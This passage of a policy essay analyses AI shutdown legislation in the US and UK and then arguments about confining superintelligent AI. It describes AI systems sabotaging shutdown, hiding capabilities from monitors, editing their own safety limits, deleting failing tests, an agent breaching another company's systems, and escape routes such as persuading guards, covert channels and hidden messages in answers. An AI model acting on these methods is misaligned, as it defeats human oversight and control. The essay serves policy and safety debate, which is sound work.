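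Within the same 90 days, the Secretary must require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Lieu's office adds throttling, or slowing a system down, to this list, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider it, along with several other milder measures. One of these is moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which could let a bank keep processing payments if the model its payment software depended on were suspended. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA's standards for carrying out a shutdown would be voluntary and could appear three months after the rules they are meant to help companies follow.

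### What it takes to order a shutdown

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would qualify:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
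- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the clause about deaths and damage requires harm. The definition of loss of control does not require an action to be risky, although the Reuters report *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises it as a risky action that the developer did not intend. Read literally, the definition would include a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. The company would have to report that within 15 days of learning about it, and the Secretary could respond with an order. The main restraint is that the order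 must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

These broad definitions partly make up for the emergency clause's requirement that an incident has already happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it as letting the government act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But a Secretary who expected a catastrophe would need to find some earlier, perhaps minor, misbehaviour to justify an order. That would probably be possible, though it is an odd basis for an emergency power.

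A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and tell users how the order may affect them. It must also confirm that it has complied, and CISA then checks this by audit, inspection or other means. The Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a shutdown could last until the Secretary or a court ended it.

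After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. At the higher rate, a company that had just reached the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days. The fines would be a much weaker deterrent for a company earning tens of billions. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would matter more to a company willing to pay the fines.

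### The events behind the bill

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the June export controls and to a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent running on OpenAI's models. It is doubtful whether the emergency power would have applied to either event.

OpenAI's agent was taking part in an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It also notes that the bill covers systems offered to others, and one of the models was unreleased. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent has left that environment once it breaks into another company's systems. It could also reply that the definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing,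 so a company that qualifies through its public products might have the same duties for its unreleased models. A court could still accept the narrower reading of the bill.

The June case matches the bill's list of covered incidents even less well. Most of those incidents involve a system acting against its makers' intentions or resisting control, whereas the Amazon researchers had shown that people could misuse Fable 5. The bill would require a covered company to be able to suspend a pattern of use that the Secretary thought likely to break the law, but the Secretary could not use the emergency power to order a suspension without a covered incident. Officials might have had to use the export law again. Congress could close both gaps with small amendments that add serious misuse to the list and make clear that the law applies to a test once it affects outsiders.

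### Prospects in Congress

In late November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. In an August interview on CNBC, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued that Congress should act quickly because advanced models were already hacking companies without authorisation. In November he proposed passing the bill in the "lame duck" session, the last weeks before a new Congress convenes on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it.

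Lieu will be better placed to do so because House Democrats, who will control the House in January, have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu also plans to release a wider bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure by the end of the year. It would set federal standards that states could strengthen. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan proposal, would stop states from adding new obligations on matters such as audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since published an outline that would let states keep laws that are more protective.

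### A ban, and a switch for the network owner

In September 2026, other members of Congress announced one bill that goes much further and another that relies mainly on guidance.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the most advanced AI systems. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a pause in advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Lieu's bill, by contrast, would have a company preserve the weights of a system it had shut down. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Like MIRI's researchers, Sanders and Casar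 want international agreements to extend the ban to other countries.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their safeguards proved inadequate, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to honour them. This is a reason to replace promises with law, but that law could be a shutdown power instead of a ban. The ban also needs an agreed definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar would include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This bar is much lower than MIRI's, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet it.

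Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would instead help organisations control the agents on their own networks. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), their Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on listing every agent in an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it and revoking its access. Private businesses could ignore the guidance, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents.

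This would help with a problem that Lieu's bill leaves open. A company that finds an unknown agent on its network can block the agent's access at once, but the agent might keep running elsewhere, and the company cannot ask the operator to shut it down until it knows who the operator is. The supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell network security or internet naming services and could gain business from the new standards.

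### A British power over data centres

The British proposals would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put forward "last-resort powers" in the House of Commons with support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. The text of Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) differs from the American bill in several ways:

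| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the government can stop | A covered company's AI system | An AI system or an entire data centre |
| Required finding | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a security or operational compromise that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Harm through human misuse | Not clearly included | Included |
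| Report to the legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, with steps towards a debate in each House |
| Emergency exercises | Not required | Required regularly |
| Restarting | No set procedure | After an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence |

Sobel's amendment addresses the supporters' point about improvisation more fully than the American bill does. It would require data centre operators to install shutdown equipment, maintain a secure channel to the government, and rehearse receiving and carrying out an order. Under the American bill, a company could keep a shutdown command for years without practising its use and discover only in an emergency which customers could not cope without the model. If a British operator broke these rules, ministers could turn off systems or close the site themselves, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the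 requirements or award compensation.

In September Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net". ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, who welcomes the proposal with reservations and thinks Britain depends too heavily on foreign technology. Boost sells a domestic alternative, but his concern is reasonable, because closing a data centre in Britain would not stop a model running in the United States, and an American order could cut off British users, as the June export controls did.

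The British government rejected the proposal that month, and the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). But the government's own amendments to the same bill, listed in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let ministers order providers of essential services, on national security grounds, to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product, even if the supplier was abroad. Such an order could disconnect a British hospital or power company from an AI system without stopping the system itself. In October the government proposed a further clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

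## The case against central supervision and shutdown powers

Britain's proposed inspection powers and the American emergency clause would give officials wide discretion over products that hospitals, banks and programmers already use. Some opponents think supporters exaggerate the dangers of AI. Others take the dangers seriously but expect that governments would misuse a shutdown power or that it would not work. Opponents draw much of their evidence from the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to take two models offline and which supporters also cite.

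### Power over companies and what they make

Officials with the power to shut down AI systems could use it for purposes unrelated to safety. A company loses customers every day its main product is offline, so it has good reason to settle quickly, and officials may get what they want just by hinting at a shutdown order. They could press a company to change how its models answer questions about an election, or help a rival by leaving its equally capable model running. In a single national or international project, the people who control the off-switch would also control the only advanced systems.

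The June order gives these worries some substance. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let its software be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a "supply chain risk". No American company had received that label before, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court when the Commerce Department's letter arrived on 12 June. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than challenge the controls in court.

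None of this proves retaliation. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to either fix a serious weakness or withdraw the model. But Michelle Lopes Maldonado (2026) notes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the government presented its evidence verbally. Outsiders therefore could not check Sacks's account or easily tell an honest security measure from a punishment.

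Supporters of a shutdown law can answer that officials used a power they already had. Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely relied on export regulations that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. That power remains if Congress rejects a shutdown law, whereas a good statute could limit it. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly proposed that the government be able to block a model if outside assessments showed unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Leaving shutdown decisions entirely to the companies also concentrates power in a few unelected executives.

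That is a good argument for some shutdown law, but a weaker one for the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced. The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult two officials, but they also serve the president, and a shutdown order would have no expiry date. An order that lapsed after a week unless a judge extended it would be harder to use as a threat. Congress would also have to close off the export route, or officials could keep using whichever power had fewer conditions.

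### Who decides, and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not made clear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off, or when a shutdown would be justified.

The official named in the bills would depend on others for the facts. The company has the logs and the engineers who understand the model, but it also has the most to lose from an order. A rival or a business partner may warn the official for its own reasons. In June the warning came from Amazon, which CEPA describes as both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor.

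How much to shut down depends on what caused the failure, which nobody may know in the first hour. If a coding agent damages a bank's accounts because the bank gave it the wrong permissions, stopping every copy of the model cuts off thousands of customers because of one customer's mistake. If the fault is in the model's weights, stopping only that agent leaves thousands of copies running with the same fault. A cautious official would stop every copy, which would usually do unnecessary harm.

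It can be hard to establish when a shutdown is justified. In June, the two sides could not agree on what had happened. Sacks said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called it narrow, and said the few minor vulnerabilities it had exposed were already known to the government and could be found with other public models. The company showed the underlying research to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert, who concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". CEPA adds that American and British agencies had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. A company could therefore pass the government's own tests and still lose its product within days.

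Maldonado proposes a fixed procedure. The government would give the company written notice and a set time to fix the problem, and would take stronger measures only if the repair failed. The seriousness of a weakness would be rated on a common scale, and the company could appeal. Officials would also have to show that the dangerous capability was not already available in open-weight or foreign models. Narrower measures were possible in June, since the government let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls.

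Maldonado's procedure would work well for a flaw that people might exploit, but it is too slow for a system that is already acting outside its permissions. A law could allow an immediate but short-lived order for an incident in progress and use her procedure for everything else. Once two companies had a dangerous capability, her rule about comparable models could also stop officials from acting on it.

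More exact definitions would not remove the problem, because nobody can list in advance every way a new kind of system might fail. A company's lawyers could argue that an unforeseen emergency was not on the list. Lieu and Moran's list seems to leave out the misuse that worried officials in June. Some vagueness is therefore hard to avoid, which makes time limits and quick court review more important.

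### What stops when a model stops

Anthropic's customers had no warning when Fable 5 went offline. Maldonado reports that British lawmakers noted hospitals, companies and researchers among its users. CEPA emphasises the harm to network defenders, who lost a tool for finding and repairing flaws while attackers could turn to Chinese models with fewer safeguards. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world, and advises organisations to plan for one.

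An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that a mandatory off-switch would itself be a security hole. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt calls and data, with a built-in means of access for the government. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The article argues that criminals or foreign states could similarly use an off-switch to bring down the AI agents inside banks, power grids and water systems.

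The article acknowledges that the Clipper Chip put secrets at risk, whereas a kill switch puts the availability of a service at risk. A more important difference is that a company can already stop a model on its own servers, so anyone who breaks into its controls can probably stop it too, with or without a law. The objection is stronger against designs that add a new route from outside, such as the secure channel between ministers and data centres that Sobel's British amendment would require. A chip that needs regular permission to keep working would be riskier still, since an attacker who blocked the permission signal could stop every such chip at once.

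Hospitals and banks can protect themselves from a shutdown by keeping a second AI supplier or a way to work without AI, as they should anyway in case of ordinary outages. Maldonado expects careful buyers to do this, and calls the expense "a real tax on productivity". These backups would also make officials readier to order a shutdown, because it would do less damage. Without backups, every new hospital or bank that comes to depend on a model makes the switch harder to use.

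### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that a shutdown causes a loss of C, an unstopped failure causes a loss of L, and the shutdown would certainly prevent the failure. If an alarm has a probability p of being genuine, ignoring it causes an average loss of p × L. A shutdown is therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose a shutdown costs $2 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss if something is wrong. An official who cares only about average cost should then order a shutdown whenever the chance that something is wrong exceeds 2/1,000, or 0.2%. Even a 99.7% chance that nothing is wrong would justify a shutdown, because the remaining 0.3% is above that threshold.

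| Chance that an alarm is genuine | False alarms for each genuine one | Cost of all the shutdowns for each failure prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 499 | $1 trillion |
| 1% | 99 | $200 billion |
| 10% | 9 | $20 billion |
| 50% | 1 | $4 billion |

When p is 1%, the policy saves $800 billion for each failure it prevents, but 99 of every 100 shutdowns are unnecessary. Few officials would keep their jobs through that many false alarms, because the victims can name the official responsible and add up their losses, while nobody can point to a disaster that did not happen. Officials also cannot measure p precisely enough to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, and the formula gives opposite answers for the two. Repeated false alarms would also drive customers to open-weight or foreign models that the government cannot switch off, an effect the $2 billion figure does not include.

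Critics can fairly add that the formula justifies almost any shutdown if L is set high enough. With L at $1,000 trillion, the threshold falls to one in 500,000, and almost any odd behaviour would meet it. The threshold can also rise. If banks and hospitals came to rely on a model so heavily that a shutdown cost $100 billion, the threshold with the original L would be 10%. If a shutdown had only a 5% chance of preventing the failure, because other copies were running elsewhere, the threshold would be C/(0.05 × L), or 4%, even with the original C and L.

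A short check can screen out many false alarms. According to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026), OpenAI told members of Congress in September 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to verify that an alert is genuine. With the original figures and a 1% chance that the alarm is genuine, acting at once costs $2 billion every time. Waiting for a reliable check costs less on average if a real failure has less than about a 20% chance of becoming unstoppable within those 30 minutes. That chance might be higher for a fast-moving system. OpenAI says it is building towards fully automatic shutdown for severe misalignment, which would save the half hour but remove the human check on false alarms.

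### Models in other countries

The British government rejected a kill switch in September 2026 mainly because the models would still exist elsewhere. *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026) reproduces a BBC report in which a Cabinet Office spokesperson argued that a British block would not stop people in other countries from building or misusing the same systems. It also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who fears superintelligence far more than most ministers do but agrees that switching off access "will do little to protect you". He expects the decisive systems to come from the United States.

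The same month, the government declined to support a separate bill from Sobel that would ban the development of superintelligence. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was still considering narrower measures against national security risks. Friction with foreign developers could also hurt Britain. Smith points out that the country has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, and cites research finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases there compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union.

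The Cabinet Office is right about theft, misuse abroad and superintelligence, but its statement addresses only part of the British proposals, which would also let ministers close a data centre on British soil. No foreign government could do that for them. ITPro reports that Clement-Jones argued for the power in the House of Lords as a way to halt a runaway system before it reached critical national infrastructure. A switch could do this without shutting the model down everywhere. Its usefulness would depend on whether the runaway system was running in Britain or only connecting to British networks from abroad.

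The objection is much weaker in the United States, where many of the leading companies are based. One letter from Washington cut off access to Fable 5 for users in every country. Maldonado notes that even there, a shutdown power applies fully only to models that a company hosts itself. She wants any safety evaluation of open-weight models to take place before they are published.

Washington's power over American AI can also drive away foreign customers. Maldonado argues that foreign buyers learned in June that American AI is a "revocable dependency", which helps Chinese developers of open-weight models. Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that nobody should read the order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital in Lyon that loses its software for more than two weeks will look for another supplier anyway. A shutdown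 law with published conditions might reassure foreign customers more than the present arrangement, under which the government can send an order by letter on a Friday evening.

### What a pause would forgo

Unlike an off-switch, which interrupts a service, a pause or a central monopoly would delay the benefits that better models might bring. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American technology think tank, made this objection to Sanders and Casar's bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He called the benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks speculative, and favored continuing safety research alongside development.

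Senator Sanders cited the creation of new viruses with the help of AI as a reason for an AI pause. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026), Juan Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, replies that these viruses infect bacteria, and that in experiments they quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus of the same kind, so they might help treat infections that drugs no longer cure. Londoño also thinks a pause would eventually let attackers of computer networks catch up with the defenders, who are now ahead.

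Supporters of a pause reply that it would only delay most of these benefits. Sanders and Casar's pause is temporary, and MIRI's treaty would spare existing models and some medical technology. This reduces the harm considerably, but a patient who dies during the pause gains nothing from a cure that arrives after it. Londoño's point about cyber defence holds if only law-abiding companies pause, because attackers then gain time to catch up. If everyone pauses, attackers also have to wait for stronger models.

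The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against central control in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. In their view, keeping powerful AI in a few hands would weaken competition and create single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient to accidents and attacks, whoever causes them.

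Their forecast somewhat weakens Castro's objection. If slow adoption holds back the benefits, hospitals and companies could keep gaining from existing models for years, and a pause in training new ones would do less harm than Castro suggests. If a new model can instead produce cures soon after its release, a pause would delay large benefits, but AI would also be advancing fast enough to strengthen the case for caution. Because the benefits are largest when the risks are hardest to dismiss, deciding whether to pause requires some estimate of those risks.

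### The fear that the other side will cheat

Castro also says that China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown for the same reason. Even if both governments preferred a joint halt to a race, each would have to consider what happens if it stops and the other continues in secret. Secret work is also more tempting during a halt than during a race, because a small lead lasts longer when the rival has stopped. A government that expects its rival to reason this way has a motive to cheat first.

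China could suspect that a halt was meant to preserve an American lead, while Americans could suspect that China would use the time to catch up in chipmaking.

Some company leaders have said that they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Amodei, who was "absolutely in favor of trying" on a similar condition. If they mean it, the obstacle is that they can't be sure others will slow down too, and inspections and penalties could provide that assurance. But such promises are easy to make as long as nobody expects the condition to be met, and neither man speaks for a government. A treaty would need the same willingness from the Chinese and US governments, and a technical means of detecting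 hidden projects.

The temptation to cheat also depends on whether leaders believe they could control a superintelligence. A government gains nothing by secretly building one it cannot control, so two governments that both accepted MIRI's view would have little reason to break the agreement. A government that thought it could control one would consider the gain worth the risk. Even the most cautious government might want AI just short of the dangerous level for its armed forces, without knowing exactly where that level is. MIRI's researchers therefore need to persuade leaders of the danger as well as design inspections, and Castro's objection will remain strong until they do.

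### What the public supports

Both sides appeal to public opinion, but survey answers depend heavily on the question. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September. In it, 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The survey had no question about a pause, and people who think AI is developing too quickly may only want stricter rules.

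Support is lower when pollsters ask about a pause. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September Politico poll in which half of American adults said that development should be paused. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Support rises again when conditions are attached. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, a majority chose one of two cautious answers about AI at the level of human experts: never develop it, or develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. Combining the two answers overstates opposition, since many developers would say that they accept the second. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (June 2026) also found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly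 three to one.

These opinions do not yet decide many votes. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll in which voters ranked AI last of 13 issues, although half thought it was moving too fast. People also have little confidence in the politicians who would control an off-switch. In the AP-NORC survey, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

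## The case that no enclosure can hold a system more capable than its keepers

Since the early 2000s, several writers on AI have argued that no barrier would hold a system far more intelligent than its guards. They make three arguments, which need separate answers. The first is that the system might persuade a guard to release it. The second is that it might find a flaw the guards had missed. The third is that a facility without either weakness would isolate the system so thoroughly that nobody could use it. In 2021 a group of computer scientists added a mathematical proof, but it settles a narrower question than their paper's title suggests.

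### Talking a guard round

Yudkowsky's 2002 web page on the AI-box experiment opens with the disagreement behind the experiment. A sceptic plans to seal an AI in hardware that can communicate with the outside world only through a text channel to its programmers. The sceptic cannot imagine being persuaded to release it and says, "I can always just say no." The other speaker replies that strong security on the box does not help if the person beside it is the weak point, and offers a bet.

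In the role-play, the AI player has at least two hours to win over the "gatekeeper", who alone can let the AI out. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. He promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept the AI in, but both let it out. *AI-Box Experiment*, a later history of the game, counts five games by Yudkowsky, with three wins and two losses, so he lost two of the next three.

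After the second game he wrote down rules for future players:

- The AI player may promise anything within the story but may not offer any real reward or make any real threat.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and willingly. Tricking someone into typing the words does not count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may resist by any means, including flat refusal.
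- The gatekeeper decides alone. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can skip the story forward a week.
- The AI player makes up the results of any test that the gatekeeper runs on the AI.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that nobody could read the winning argument and declare that it would not have worked on them. His wins refute the claim that nobody could be persuaded over a text link, since a human managed it, but they don't show how often it would happen. His five opponents had approached him. Even if they had been a random sample, three releases in five would fit a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

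Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell whether the winning argument worked only because the exchange was a game. A gatekeeper might give in because the result would teach other people to take AI risk seriously, an argument that a real machine could not use. Yudkowsky denies any trickery. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, also of MIRI, he recalls a game with $20 at stake and says he did not simply offer the gatekeeper $21 to concede.

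Other players have had mixed results. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached the gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. It reports that many gatekeepers in his games and Yudkowsky's released the AI, but not all. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, a player called Tuxedage reported winning twice. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. One commenter on that post said they would have answered every offer by agreeing that it might be true and refusing anyway.

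Some differences between the game and a real case would favor the AI, and others would favor the guards. A superintelligent system could be far more persuasive than any human player, and could talk to many guards over months. But real guards would have much more to lose than $20, and their employer could let them wait overnight and get a second opinion, which the game's rules forbid. A facility could also require several people to approve a release. If an argument had a one-in-ten chance of persuading each of three guards independently, it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of persuading all three. But guards with the same training who hear the same argument are not independent, so the true chance would be somewhere between one in a thousand and one in ten.

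A confined system could influence its keepers without asking for release, since a guard who would never open the box might still follow its advice. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, and found that even this raises considerable problems of control. Armstrong warns in a related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, that users could fall into traps, be manipulated, or come to depend on the AI's answers.

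Researchers have since looked for ways to remove the motive to manipulate. In one design, a computer occasionally hides one of the system's answers from everyone and later scores it against what really happened. The system earns rewards only for these unread answers. It can't predict which answers will be hidden, so its best policy is to answer every question as though no one will read the answer. This works if the system pursues the reward, but a misaligned system, which the box is supposed to guard against, might pursue something else.

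### Finding a flaw

A confined AI could leak information even if its guards could not be fooled. In *The AI containment problem*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy applies Lampson's idea of covert channels to AI. For example, an AI that controlled its computer's cooling fan could vary the fan's speed to send Morse code.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took up the same problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made it widely known. According to a summary of the book by IEET, a technology ethics institute, a machine without a radio might still produce radio waves by moving electrons around inside its processors. The keepers could block those waves with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops radio signals, but only if someone had first thought that the machine might use radio.

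The keepers have to close every flaw, while the system needs to find only one. Suppose that a box has n flaws unknown to its keepers, and that the system has a chance q of finding each of them, independently of the others. The chance that the box holds is then (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Unknown flaws | System finds 5% of flaws | System finds 20% | System finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 1% | about one in a million |
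| 3 | 86% | 51% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A box with 20 flaws has a reasonable chance of holding a system that is mediocre at finding them, but almost no chance of holding one that is good at it. This difference is the core of the argument, and it explains why a good record with weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. As the bottom row shows, no system can escape a box without flaws, however intelligent it is, so the conclusion depends on real boxes always having flaws.

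Experience with ordinary software supports that premise. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 study that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks built around language models. But those frameworks were designed for convenience, and a purpose-built box could be far simpler. Cutting a cable stops every attack that needs the cable, including attacks no human could invent. Simplicity therefore helps more than cleverness, but the keepers can never be sure they have accounted for every kind of attack.

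The essay *Option control*, which examines ways of limiting what an AI can do, distinguishes two advantages that a superintelligent system might have. It might devise plans that no human would think of, and it might carry them out without any human noticing until too late. Monitoring can make up for the first advantage, since keepers can recognise an odd network connection without having predicted it, but not for the second. To notice such a plan in time, the keepers would probably need help from other very capable AI systems, which they would then have to trust not to cooperate with the confined one.

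### A box tight enough to be safe

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that somebody could perfectly confine an AI by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never going near them. They call such an AI "safe, but useless", because people build a superintelligence to get things they cannot produce themselves.

They then imagine an AI that may talk to one person, Alice, in the hope that she will bring new technology into the world. If humans could not have invented the technology, Alice will have to do many things she does not fully understand. The AI has in effect acquired arms and legs, they write. "It's just that we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'" Even if she is extremely suspicious, she may be unable to check whether a machine has a second function that nobody mentioned to her.

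Bostrom considered "stunting" the system as well as isolating it, which means making it weaker, for example by running it on inferior hardware. According to *Superintelligence 13 capability control methods*, a reading-group guide to his book, he thought it would be hard to stunt a system enough to stop it improving itself beyond human control while keeping it useful.

The keepers could also restrict the system's answers to "yes" or "no", as Yampolskiy has suggested. Each answer carries one bit of information, so 20 answers can pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰). That is enough to choose among drugs that chemists have already designed, but far too slow for designing a new one. A single wrong answer could also do harm, for example if the question is whether a reactor is safe to start.

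The system's freedom in choosing an answer matters more. If the keepers would accept any of k different answers, the system's choice among them can carry up to log₂ k bits that it selected for its own reasons. A request for a number's prime factors, written in order of size, has only one correct answer, so the choice carries 0 bits. A computer program with 100 places where either of two wordings would work has 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable versions, so the choice can carry 100 bits, or roughly 12 characters of hidden message. If the keepers' tests also pass some versions with a harmful function, k is larger still.

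Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they write that using the system at all means losing the safety. If the system factors a large number, its keepers can check the answer by multiplying the factors together, and a simple program can check each step of a formal proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. A boxed system could therefore supply a good deal of valuable mathematics. But the argument does hold for most of what companies want to sell. Nobody can verify a business strategy, a new drug or a large program in this way, and a customer who wants an agent to act on the internet needs the box to be open.

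Yudkowsky and Soares now regard the debate as "quaint", because companies connect their models to the internet anyway. They think a company that kept its AI tightly boxed would lose out to a more reckless competitor. But that disadvantage comes from competitive pressure, which a treaty or a licensing law could change.

### A proof about checking for harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) tried to prove mathematically that containment is impossible. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the result. Containing the machine means stopping R when it would harm people and letting it run when it would not. A keeper therefore needs a checking program, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm anyone. They prove that no checker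 can do this for every program and input.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself finish, and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

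Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would solve this impossible problem:

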